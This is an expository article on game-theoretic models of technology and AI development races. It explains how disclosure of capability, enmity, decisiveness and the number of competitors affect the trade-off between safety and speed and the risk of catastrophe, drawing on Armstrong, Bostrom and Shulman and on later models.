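# Information sharing and the trade-off between safety and speed in game models of arms races

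## The race as a game: payoffs, speed, safety and information

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Game theorists treat a race for a dangerous technology, such as a new class of weapon or a very capable AI system, as a contest in which each competitor can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Whoever finishes first gains the most, but an accident may harm everyone, including those who were careful. Game theorists also use these models to study what happens when rivals know more about each other. The effect depends a good deal on what the rivals learn, because "information sharing" covers acts as different as opening a laboratory to inspectors and publishing a discovery.

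### Two developers and four numbers

Two developers, A and B, each choose to be careful or to rush without seeing the other's choice. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second; higher is better.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A rushes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 by being careful and 5 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets 0 by being careful and 1 by rushing. A therefore does better by rushing whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs. Both rush and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the only one in this game is for both to rush.

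This is the *prisoner's dilemma*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines by the order of each player's payoffs, from best to worst: rushing alone, both being careful, both rushing, and being careful alone. The entry points out that the argument requires only that each player know its own payoffs. So in a single play, learning what B wants or plans gives A no reason to be careful.

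If the payoff for rushing alone falls from 5 to 2, care becomes the best response to a careful rival (3 against 2), while rushing is still the best response to a rival who rushes (1 against 0). There are now two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both rush, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. If A thinks B will be careful with probability p, care is worth 3p to A and rushing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so A should be careful when p is above one half. Game theorists call this a *trust dilemma* or *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied the story to disarmament, arguing that a state that prefers universal disarmament may still arm itself because it doubts the others.

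The game becomes *chicken* if the payoff for rushing alone returns to 5 and the payoff for joint rushing falls from 1 to −2. Rushing is still best against a careful rival, but being careful is now best against a rival who rushes, since 0 beats −2. In each of the two stable outcomes, one developer rushes and the other is careful. In a third equilibrium, each rushes with probability one half, so both rush a quarter of the time. A developer in this game gains by convincing its rival that it will certainly rush.

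| Game | Both careful | Rushing alone | Careful alone | Both rush | Stable outcomes in fixed choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | both rush |
| Trust dilemma | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | both careful, or both rush |
| Chicken | 3 | 5 | 0 | −2 | one rushes, one is careful |

Each payoff in the table depends on the circumstances of the race. The 5 falls to 2 if victory brings little advantage over the loser, or if a technology built in haste is likely to ruin its owner. The 1 falls to −2 if two hasty projects together are much more dangerous than one. The 0 represents how badly a developer fares if it is careful while its rival rushes, and Jervis regards fear of that outcome as the strongest force behind arms competition. His example is the American debate over a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, in which the two sides disagreed about how bad that outcome would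 be. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

In practice the payoffs change together, because a disaster hurts both sides. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint about states that compete to build AI far beyond human ability, put the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15 per cent. We can apply that figure to the first table by assuming that a disaster lowers each developer's payoff by C. If one rushing developer creates the whole 15 per cent risk and a second adds nothing, every payoff falls by 0.15C except those for joint care. Once C passes about 13, rushing alone yields less than 3 and the game is a trust dilemma. If a second rushing developer doubles the risk to 30 per cent, the game becomes chicken when C passes about 7,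 and past about 13 care is best whatever the rival does. Which game the rivals are in therefore depends both on how much they fear disaster and on whether a second rushing developer adds to the risk.

Roussel and colleagues also consider races in which one state is ahead, which the symmetrical tables leave out. For some parameter values, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway and fears catastrophe, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

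### Speed, safety and time

The reward for being the only competitor to rush depends on the *safety-speed trade-off*, the assumption that precautions slow a competitor down or reduce its chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call safety "a tax on capability" because checks and staged deployment slow a project down. *Capability* here means how fast a competitor could develop the technology if it took no precautions.

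Models represent the trade-off between safety and speed in different ways. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a fixed exchange rate, in which a safe move advances a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose any speed from zero (a pause) to one (full racing) at every moment, and a firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds. This range allows *pacing*, an intermediate option in which firms hold development to the speed at which safety advances.

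The rewards of haste also come earlier than the penalties. In the *Falling Behind* experiment, an unsafe move earns 2.4 in that round against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe move earns 1 and 0.6 respectively. Both players earn more per round when both are unsafe than when both are safe. The penalty comes only at the end, when a player who wins or ties for first place may suffer a setback. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play a race with the same round payoffs, and the risk depends on how many unsafe choices a company has made over the whole race.

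A player's *discount factor*, written δ, is the weight it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ = 0.8, a payoff of 10 in the next round counts as 8 now. Impatience lowers δ, and so does the chance that there will be no next round. The race in *Falling Behind* lasts at least five rounds and then ends with probability 0.2 after each, so from the fifth round on, a player who cares only about expected earnings behaves as if δ were 0.8. If a single breakthrough may end a race next month, δ is low even if the competitors are patient.

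Repeating the game can sustain care even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both developers follow a rule called *grim*, under which each is careful until the other rushes, then rushes forever. With the payoffs in the first table, staying careful yields 3 in every round, for a total of 3/(1 − δ), where δ is the discount factor. Rushing now yields 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Care is at least as good as rushing whenever δ is at least one half. At δ = 0.8, the totals are 15 for care and 9 for rushing. Joint rushing is also an equilibrium, so patience doesn't guarantee restraint. The threat works only if each developer can see what the other did in the last round.

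### What a rival may not know

A competitor can lack information about its rival in two ways. Under *incomplete information*, a player does not know a fixed fact about its rival, such as its capability or its aims. For example, B does not know whether A's payoff for rushing alone is 5 or 2. Under *imperfect monitoring*, a player sees what its rival does only with error, with delay or in part. For example, B knows all the payoffs, but in one month out of ten it mistakes care for haste. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, defines his subject by the players' different knowledge of the game they are repeating, and treats actions that players cannot observe separately. One truthful disclosure can be enough to tell B a fixed fact, but B has to keep monitoring A's conduct because it may change from month to month.

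Informing a rival does not always make a race safer. Suppose A has the prisoner's dilemma payoffs, which give 5 for rushing alone, and B has the trust dilemma payoffs, which give 2. A will rush whatever B does. B does not know this and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that A will be careful, so B expects 2.1 from being careful and 1.7 from rushing, and is careful. If B learns A's true payoffs, B rushes too. B then gets 1 instead of 0, but two projects are now rushing instead of one. The encyclopedia entry calls a game of this shape a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma, because the bad outcome depends on one player knowing the other's preferences.

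The effect reverses if both developers have the trust dilemma payoffs. If each thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that the other will be careful, each expects a payoff of 0.9 from being careful and 1.3 from rushing, so both rush by mistake. Learning each other's true payoffs would let them be careful, though each would still have to expect the other to be careful too.

### Four things that rivals can share

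*Capability* is what a rival could do at full speed. Roussel and colleagues combine computing power, research progress and national wealth into one measure of the gap between two states. A developer that learns the size of the gap knows how much it could gain by taking fewer safety precautions, and this knowledge can increase the danger in Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model.

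*Conduct* is what a rival is doing, including whether it tests before release, how fast it is building, and whether it has kept to a pause. The grim rule depends on this kind of information. Jervis adds that a state able to survive being cheated can wait to see what the other does rather than act at the first ambiguous sign. Good information about conduct is most useful to a competitor that still has time to respond.

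*Intentions* are what a rival wants and would do if others held back. The outcome of a trust dilemma depends on them, but they are hard to share. Jervis notes that a hunter who voices doubts about the others gives them reason to doubt him. He adds that leaders cannot bind their successors, so even an honest statement of aims may go out of date.

*Technical knowledge* covers discoveries and safety methods. It changes what a rival can do, whereas the other kinds of information change what a developer believes about its rival. A shared discovery speeds up the recipient, while a shared safety method lets the recipient take care with less loss of speed. The safety method therefore weakens the trade-off between safety and speed, though it may also make the recipient willing to go faster.

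A single act can share several of these kinds of information at once. For example, a developer that publishes the results of a safety test shows that it runs such tests, reveals something about how strong its system is, and may teach rivals the method.

### Origins

The first mathematical model of an arms race contained no choices. Lewis Fry Richardson began it while serving in an ambulance unit in the First World War and published a version in 1919. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) describes two countries with arms x and y, which change according to dx/dt = ky − ax + g and dy/dt = lx − by + h. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, a and b measure the "fatigue" caused by its own arms, and g and h are standing grievances. If the grievances are positive, arms settle at a fixed level when ab is greater than kl and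 grow without limit when ab is smaller. Each country reacts immediately to the other's true level of arms, so the equations do not account for secrecy or error. Richardson said that they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) cites his book *Arms and Insecurity*, which he published himself on microfilm in the 1940s. The 1960 edition, published after his death, brought the model a wide readership.

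Choice became part of the analysis in January 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians to study military strategy. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues there play a game with the structure of the prisoner's dilemma a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the story about prisoners. Work on players' ignorance followed in the 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned a series of reports from a group that included Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns. The group started from the problem of gradual disarmament, in which neither side knew what a given agreement would be worth to it, because neither was sure of the other's arsenal and production technology. Their reports of 1966 to 1968 founded the theory of repeated games with incomplete information, and were published as a book in 1995. In the basic model, as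 Sylvain Sorin describes it in his review of the book, a game is picked at random from a known list, and the players may learn something about which one it is. They then play it repeatedly, drawing what conclusions they can from each other's moves.

An informed player reveals its knowledge by using it. Gilpin and Sandholm (2008), in *Solving two-person zero-sum repeated games of incomplete information*, describe this as a trade-off between short-term gain and a lasting advantage. Suppose an attacker knows which of two sites is valuable, while the defender thinks each is equally likely to be valuable and can guard only one per round. The attacker scores 1 by hitting the valuable site unguarded and 0 otherwise, and the defender sees which site is attacked but not the result. An attacker who always targets the valuable site scores one half on average in the first round and nothing afterwards,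 because the defender then knows which site to guard. An attacker who ignores its knowledge and picks a site at random averages a quarter in every round.

Aumann and Maschler proved the general result for games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Let p be the uninformed player's initial probabilities over the games on the list, and u(p) what the informed player can secure per round if its play reveals nothing. In the infinitely long game, the informed player can secure Cav u(p), where Cav u is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u. When u is itself concave, as in the example of the two sites, the informed player does best to conceal what it knows; for other shapes, it does better to reveal some or all of it. The theorem does not cover a race in which both sides can lose everything. In games of mixed interests, according to Sorin's account of the reports, incomplete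 information and the possibility of cheating can rule out cooperation in equilibrium even where it would benefit both players.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A model shows what follows from its assumptions, and changing them one at a time shows which ones a result depends on. It cannot show that the assumptions fit the situation being modelled. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the international conflicts they are used to explain. The fit is loose for AI as well. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match 604 risks involving several strategic actors to six standard games, and each risk matched three games on average. They had asked for every plausible match, which raises the count, but a verbal description of a risk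 does not determine the payoffs.

Experiments test whether people behave as the equilibrium predicts when the payoffs are certain. Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, describes an experiment at RAND in which equilibrium play over a hundred rounds would have earned the two players nothing and 50 cents, and full cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They earned 40 and 65 cents. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against Nash's theory, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, proposed a "split-the-difference principle" to supplement the standard theory. John Nash replied that the pair had really played one long game, in which something close to the grim rule was nearly an equilibrium. Laboratory experiments cannot show whether governments or companies face such payoffs, because the experimenter sets them.

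Historical records describe races with real stakes, but they can rarely be used to tell one explanation from another. Richardson saw the rapid growth of military spending before 1914 as support for his equations. Smith points out that spending can grow in the same way when each country responds to its own internal pressures, or when both respond to a third country. Surveys of the statistical work find limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan appeared to fit such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seemed to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

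Developers' statements are the most direct evidence of how competitors see the race, but also the hardest to weigh. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for the industry to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* takes his proposal as its starting point. In all three games above, however, a developer does better when its rival is careful, whether or not it plans to be careful itself, so a developer that intends to rush has as much reason to call for restraint as one that doesn't.

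## What happens when rivals learn each other's capability

The claim that a race can become more dangerous when competitors know more about each other comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that *AI & Society* published in 2016. The report models a race to build the first powerful AI and compares how careful the teams would be under three states of knowledge. In the model, the race is safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own.

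### A race decided by capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete to build an AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and the *capability spread* μ, with every value equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's level of safety.

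Suppose one team has capability 1.2 and chooses safety 0.9, while another has capability 1.0 and chooses safety 0.6. The scores are 0.3 and 0.4, so the weaker team wins, and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent.

A team can gain at most one point of score by dropping its precautions. That is enough to make up for any shortfall in capability if μ is 0.5, but seldom enough if μ is 5.

A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that built it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

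### Three states of knowledge

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the teams have no reason to behave differently, so they all choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is esε/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε when the team wins, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(en), and if that exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety.

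When each team knows only its own capability x, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. Suppose two teams each set their safety at a fixed multiple k of their capability. A rival's score then rises by 1 − k for each extra unit of capability, so a team that cuts its safety by ε overtakes rivals up to ε/(1 − k) more capable than itself. This raises its chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ), and the win is worth ekx. The expected loss from the lower safety is ε times the team's existing chance of winning, x/μ. The expected gain and loss are equal when ek = 1 − k, so k = 1/(1 + e) and the team's safety is x/(1 + e). With n teams, the same reasoning gives x/(en − e + 1).

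When all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. If the leader's safety is s, the second team can win by setting its own safety just below s − Δ. It would then get about s − Δ, compared with (1 − e)s if it let the leader win. It has no reason to try as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e.

The disaster risk is one minus the winner's safety, averaged over all the capabilities that the teams might have. For two teams, the formulas reduce to these:

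| What the teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk when μ is small | Risk when μ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(2e) | 1 − μ/(2e) | 0, from μ = 2e |
| Their own capability | x/(1 + e) | 1 − 2μ/(3(1 + e)) | (1 + e)²/(3μ²), from μ = 1 + e |
| Every capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(3e) | e/μ − e²/(3μ²), from μ = e |

Some values show how the order changes:

| Enmity e | Capability spread μ | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities public |
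|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge in three rows and safer in the remaining one. Nobody can measure μ or e for a real race, so the figures are useful only for comparing one state of knowledge with another.

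Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, point out that before anyone's capability is settled, each team has an equal chance of winning. Its expected payoff is therefore the expected safety multiplied by a constant. So if the teams could choose at that stage how much they would know about capabilities, they would all choose the option with the lowest risk of disaster. Once a team knows that it is strong or weak, its interests may differ from the others'.

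### Wide gaps and close rivals

Disclosure can raise or lower the risk, depending on the capability gap it reveals. Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader has capability 1.2. If the leader knows only its own capability, it chooses safety 0.6, which leaves a 40 per cent risk. If it learns that its rival has capability 0.3, the gap is 0.9 and the leader raises its safety to 0.9, so the risk falls to 10 per cent. If it learns instead that the rival has capability 1.1, the gap is 0.1 and the leader cuts its safety to 0.1, so the risk rises to 90 per cent.

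When μ is at most 1 + e, disclosure makes the winner more careful if Δ/e exceeds x/(1 + e), which means the gap is more than e/(1 + e) of the leader's capability. With two teams and evenly spread capabilities, this happens with probability 1/(1 + e), or in half of races at e = 1 and two thirds at e = 0.5. A less hostile rival gives up more readily, so a smaller gap is enough to reassure the leader.

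This is why public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when enmity and spread are low. At μ = 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the risk is 0.83 whether capabilities are public or private. Halving the enmity lowers the risk to 0.78 if capabilities are private and to 0.67 if they are public.

When the capability spread is high, most winners who know only their own capability are strong enough to choose complete safety. Disclosure can't make these teams more careful, but it can lead them to take more risk by revealing a close rival. With private knowledge, a race is dangerous only if every team is weak, and Armstrong and colleagues show that the probability of this shrinks in proportion to 1/μⁿ. With public knowledge, the second team only has to be close to the first, and the probability of that shrinks in proportion to 1/μ. With two teams, doubling a large μ therefore cuts the risk to a quarter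 under private knowledge but only to about half under public knowledge.

Armstrong and colleagues call the harmful case an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm from spreading true information. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know about capability when enmity and the capability spread are both low, and keeping it secret when either is high. They add that secrecy may damage the trust needed for an agreement.

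### When the highest score does not always win

In this model the slightest advantage in score settles the race. Two equally capable teams that know they are equal therefore undercut each other until neither takes any precautions. Real research involves luck, and a team that is slightly behind may still get there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the rest of the model, for two states developing a military technology, but made victory a matter of probability. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety, state 1 wins with probability

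exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂)).

This is a *logistic contest function*, and m is the *decisiveness* of the race. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 62 per cent chance of winning at m = 5 and 88 per cent at m = 20. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Roussel and colleagues use a function of the same form, with a measure of technological uncertainty in place of 1/m.

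Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are searching widely for an approach that works, and high when the technology is a new version of something they already know how to build. They found that greater decisiveness always increases risk when capabilities are unknown or private, unless the risk is zero. When capabilities are public, risk is higher in the limit of a perfectly decisive race than in a race decided by chance, but between those extremes greater decisiveness doesn't necessarily increase it.

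Whether public or private knowledge is safer also depends on m. In an example with a capability spread of 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is safer when m is below about 6 and riskier above it.

Disclosure does the most harm when two states learn that they are evenly matched, because they then race hardest. This is also where lower decisiveness (m), which gives luck a larger role in who wins, raises safety the most. Near a tie, each extra unit of performance raises the chance of winning by m/4. The model's payoffs then imply that two equally capable states choose safety of 2/(em), where e is enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity of 0.9, safety is 0.11 at m = 20, 0.37 at m = 6 and 0.74 at m = 3.

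States that know only their own capability respond more slowly when luck starts to matter more. In a decisive race, the eventual winner usually has a comfortable lead without knowing it, so a little more luck hardly changes its chance of winning or its choice of safety. A weak state never learns that it is far behind, so it keeps taking risks in the hope that its rival is weak too. More luck also lets these reckless weak states win more often, which partly offsets the benefit of both sides taking more care.

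The threshold of 6 is specific to that example. In a perfectly decisive race with the same spread and enmity, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a risk of about 0.495 under both private and public knowledge. The example's spread is therefore very close to the one at which disclosure makes no difference to the average risk in such a race.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a general condition for public knowledge to be the more dangerous as m grows without limit. It appears both in the journal and in their draft of August 2023 as

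μ > ((1 + e)³ + e²)/(3e).

The cube seems to be a mistake. Setting the two large-μ formulas in the table above against each other gives

μ > ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e), for μ of at least 1 + e.

At e = 0.5, the threshold is 1.67 with the square and 2.42 with the cube. At a spread of 2, which is between these thresholds, the risk is 0.19 with private knowledge and 0.23 with public knowledge, so the square is correct. Using the cube makes the range where disclosure is more dangerous look smaller than it is, but it doesn't change the broader conclusion that disclosure is more dangerous in a highly decisive race with a large enough spread.

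Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capability is better early in research or in a novel field, and that secrecy is better in the last stages of a race. As an example of harm from secrecy, they cite the American missile build-up of the late 1950s, which followed a mistaken belief that the Soviet Union was far ahead. Their advice is hard to apply because a government would have to judge how decisive the race is before deciding what to publish. Competitors may also disagree about how decisive it is. A state may cut corners on safety if it thinks its rival considers the race decisive, even if it does not think so itself.

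### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In both models so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. In practice, a competitor that loses may also have run dangerous tests along the way. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for this by making overall safety a weighted average, with weight γ on the winner's safety and 1 − γ on the loser's, where γ lies between 1/2 and 1.

The race becomes more dangerous as weight shifts from the winner to the loser. If neither state knows any capability, the race is perfectly decisive, and enmity is 1, then each state's safety is γμ/2. With μ = 1.5 and all the weight on the winner, safety is 0.75 and the risk is 0.25. With equal weights, safety falls to 0.375 and the risk rises to 0.625.

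Part of the reason is that each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions. It bears the full loss of speed, but some of the protection now goes to its rival if the rival wins. The loser is also likely to be the less capable state, which tends to take fewer precautions. In their simulations with public capabilities, risk rose steadily as the loser's share increased, at both m = 5 and m = 10.

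A state's care also depends on how much its rival fears disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues let this fear vary and found that a state with a strong fear of disaster takes fewer precautions when it faces a rival that fears disaster less. A competitor therefore cannot predict how the other side will behave from its capability alone.

### More competitors

Disclosure may be harder to arrange among many developers than between two, and the number of developers also affects the risk directly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams always raises the risk when capabilities are unknown or public, unless the risk is already zero. With e = 1 and μ = 1.5, increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk from 0.25 to 0.70 when capabilities are unknown and from 0.52 to 0.75 when they are public.

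With private knowledge, adding teams can raise or lower the risk. At enmity 0.5 and a spread of 1.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 0.33 to 0.58. At a spread of 5, the same change lowers it from 0.03 to about 0.01. The risk can fall because only weak teams take risks in the private case, and with more teams the best one is less likely to be weak.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) uses a different model to reach the more familiar conclusion that having more competitors makes a race more dangerous. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of intellectual tasks, and divide limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more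 likely to be catastrophic.

They also identify a critical number of firms. Below that number, a firm expects to gain from achieving AGI, but above it, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an account of the research by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explained that a company may as well try to win because a catastrophe caused by another firm would hurt it whether or not it had stayed in the race.

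The critical number of firms matters for policies that restrict resources such as computing power. In this model, giving each firm more resources always speeds up the expected arrival of AGI, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses at the critical number. With few firms, more resources can make AGI safer because firms use some of them for precautions.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) had earlier reached nearly the opposite result about the number of competitors. In its model, each player decides how few restrictions to place on its technology, and the least restricted version alone determines whether a catastrophe occurs. A player that is more cautious than the others lowers its chance of winning without making anyone safer, so all players end up equally reckless. Two is the worst number of competitors because, with more players, a small advantage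 is less likely to decide who wins, which weakens the incentive to take the extra risk.

That conclusion depends on how much the players want to win. Let π be the value of victory to the most eager player, measured against a loss of 1 from catastrophe. Polborn's condition for a level of recklessness to be stable implies that, with N players, the pressure to loosen restrictions is proportional to (N − 1)π/(N(N + π)). Even within this model, a third player reduces this pressure only if π is below 1, meaning that the most eager player fears catastrophe more than it wants victory. If π is above 1, a third player increases the pressure.

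### One move, fixed capability and no agreements

The safest case in Armstrong and colleagues' model is also the hardest to bring about, because it requires teams to be ignorant of their own capability. Armstrong and colleagues defend this assumption for the AI research of their time, writing that people knew what money and skills they had but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it. Emery-Xu and colleagues treat complete ignorance as a lower limit on what states know, since a state usually has some understanding of how to build a new technology. Disclosure rules also cannot remove a developer's knowledge of its own test results. The useful comparison for policy is therefore between private and public capability. Whether making capability public increases or reduces safety depends on enmity, capability spread and decisiveness.

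The teams also choose their safety level once and cannot change it in response to a rival's conduct, so disclosure can only change how large a risk they are willing to take at the start. Disclosure can have a different effect in races that unfold over time, where it helps competitors respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, for example, firms find it harder to sustain a careful pace when rivals' capabilities stay hidden until deployment, and in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) less timely information leads firms to push a dangerous technology further before they stop.

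Capability also stays fixed throughout the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for short races, since a state cannot greatly increase its military budget in the time available. In a race that lasts for years, a competitor could react to news of a rival's lead by raising more money or hiring more people. It could also drop out, which states in the model cannot do. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest studying a version in which each state decides how much to spend, since most states have never invested in a nuclear weapons programme.

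The model also simplifies the trade-off between speed and safety by assuming that each unit of safety reduces the score by exactly one unit, whether it comes from the first basic test or the last expensive one. In their August 2023 draft, Emery-Xu and colleagues call this assumption restrictive and cite earlier work by Trager and others in which states chose more safety when the trade-off was more concave. They add that uncertainty about whether safety research works would make a cautious state invest less in it. Neither point establishes whether disclosure would do more good or harm under a different trade-off.

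The model also assumes that teams cannot make agreements. Bova and colleagues relaxed this assumption by adding a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI developers to donate a large part of any enormous profits to good causes. The clause takes effect only if every team signs it. It narrows the difference between winning and losing, which affects the teams' choices in the same way as reducing enmity.

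If the winner must give away a share τ of its profits, and the firms consider this donation d times as bad as a disaster, then effective enmity is e(1 − τ)/(1 − τd). Suppose enmity is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, so that without a clause it would choose a safety level of 0.3. A promise to donate half the profits, with d = 0.4, lowers effective enmity to 0.625 and raises the leader's safety to 0.48.

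Public knowledge of capability looks more useful in this version of the race. Bova and colleagues compared clauses that firms adopt before any leader emerges with clauses they adopt once every firm's capability is public. The range of clauses that all the firms would gain by joining was often wider when capabilities were public. Firms that had signed early seldom had reason to withdraw after learning their position in the race. The result still depends on the winner keeping its promise, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with such powerful technology might be able to disrupt any legal attempt to enforce that promise.

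## Sharing discoveries and safety methods, and the speed of the race

In a race that lasts for years, competitors learn about each other's results as well as each other's capability. These results include milestones passed, failed approaches and ways to make a system safer. Economists have modeled how such news changes the pace of research, mostly in patent races, where the winner takes the prize and nobody risks a disaster.

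### A small known lead can end a race

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when competitors keep racing and when all but one give up. In its simplest case, two firms pay the same running cost, and a firm's chance of making the discovery rises with the time it has spent on research. Either firm would expect a profit if it were alone, but both would expect a loss if neither ever quit.

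A firm with even the slightest head start then faces no competition. If both firms kept going, the early firm would be the first to gain enough experience to make continuing worthwhile even against a competitor. From then on it would never quit, so the late firm would have to quit. The late firm foresees this and drops out at once, even though it might have won by luck.

The argument fails if the follower can overtake. Fudenberg and colleagues show this with a two-stage race, in which a lucky firm can finish the first stage ahead of a more experienced rival. Suppose the prize is worth 20, the interest rate is 5 per cent, and a firm in the final stage pays 1 a year to win at a rate of 0.2 a year. Being in the final stage is then worth 12 to a firm that is there alone and 6.7 to each firm if both are there. First-stage research also costs 1 a year and succeeds at a rate of 0.1 a year. Its expected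 yearly gain is 1.2 while neither firm has succeeded, which exceeds the cost, but only 0.67 once the rival has. Both firms therefore work on the first stage until one succeeds, and the other then quits. Fudenberg and colleagues assume that the success becomes public at once. A firm that had not heard of it would have no such reason to quit.

A race also keeps going when firms are slow to learn of a rival's effort. In their third model, a firm can advance one or two steps per period, and it sees its rival's effort only after the period ends. Suppose the prize is 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step, or sprint, costs 3. The leader needs one more step and the follower needs two, and a tie gives each an even chance of the prize. The follower would sprint to force a tie if it knew the leader would take a single step, but it would quit if it knew the leader would sprint, and then the leader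 would have no need to sprint. In equilibrium, the leader sprints with probability 0.7, and the follower sprints with probability 0.2 and otherwise quits.

A follower two steps behind always quits, because the leader would notice it trying to catch up before it could draw level. Halving the delay before competitors learn of each other's effort halves the largest gap at which a follower still competes, and as the delay approaches zero, any lead ends the race. The leader then proceeds at a slower pace, which takes fewer resources, so faster news of effort slows this race down.

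The result holds only if the prize is too small for two firms that never quit to both expect a profit. Otherwise, neither has a reason to leave. A government that considers a technology essential to its security may value winning so highly that news of a rival's small lead would not make it give up.

### Hidden successes and hidden failures

Secrecy can also slow research. *Competitive Experimentation with Private Information* (Moscarini and Squintani, 2007) models two firms that pursue the same invention without knowing how hard it is. Each has private information about how promising the invention is, and each pays a running cost until it succeeds or quits for good. A firm with favorable information hides it, because revealing it would attract competition. A firm with unfavorable information may then give up on a project that the combined evidence would support.

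Each firm's private signal in their model is equivalent to knowing how long a small pilot experiment took to succeed. Suppose that before any pilots the firms expect one success a month on average, and the prize is worth three times the monthly cost of research. Firm A's pilot took two months and firm B's succeeded immediately. If they pool this evidence, both work for 3.0 months before giving up. If they don't, A quits after 2.6 months and B continues alone until month 3.4. The total research is the same, but some of it happens later.

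If both pilots took two months, secrecy has the opposite effect. With pooled evidence, both firms would stop after 2.0 months. When the evidence is secret, they continue to 2.6 months, because each takes the other's persistence as a sign of promising evidence. When one quits, the other realises that its rival's signal was bad and quits too. Moscarini and Squintani call this the "survivor's curse". Averaged over all signals, secrecy makes research too slow if society is impatient enough, because the delay then outweighs the excess research. In their model, two competing firms that see both signals choose the efficient stopping time without any agreement.

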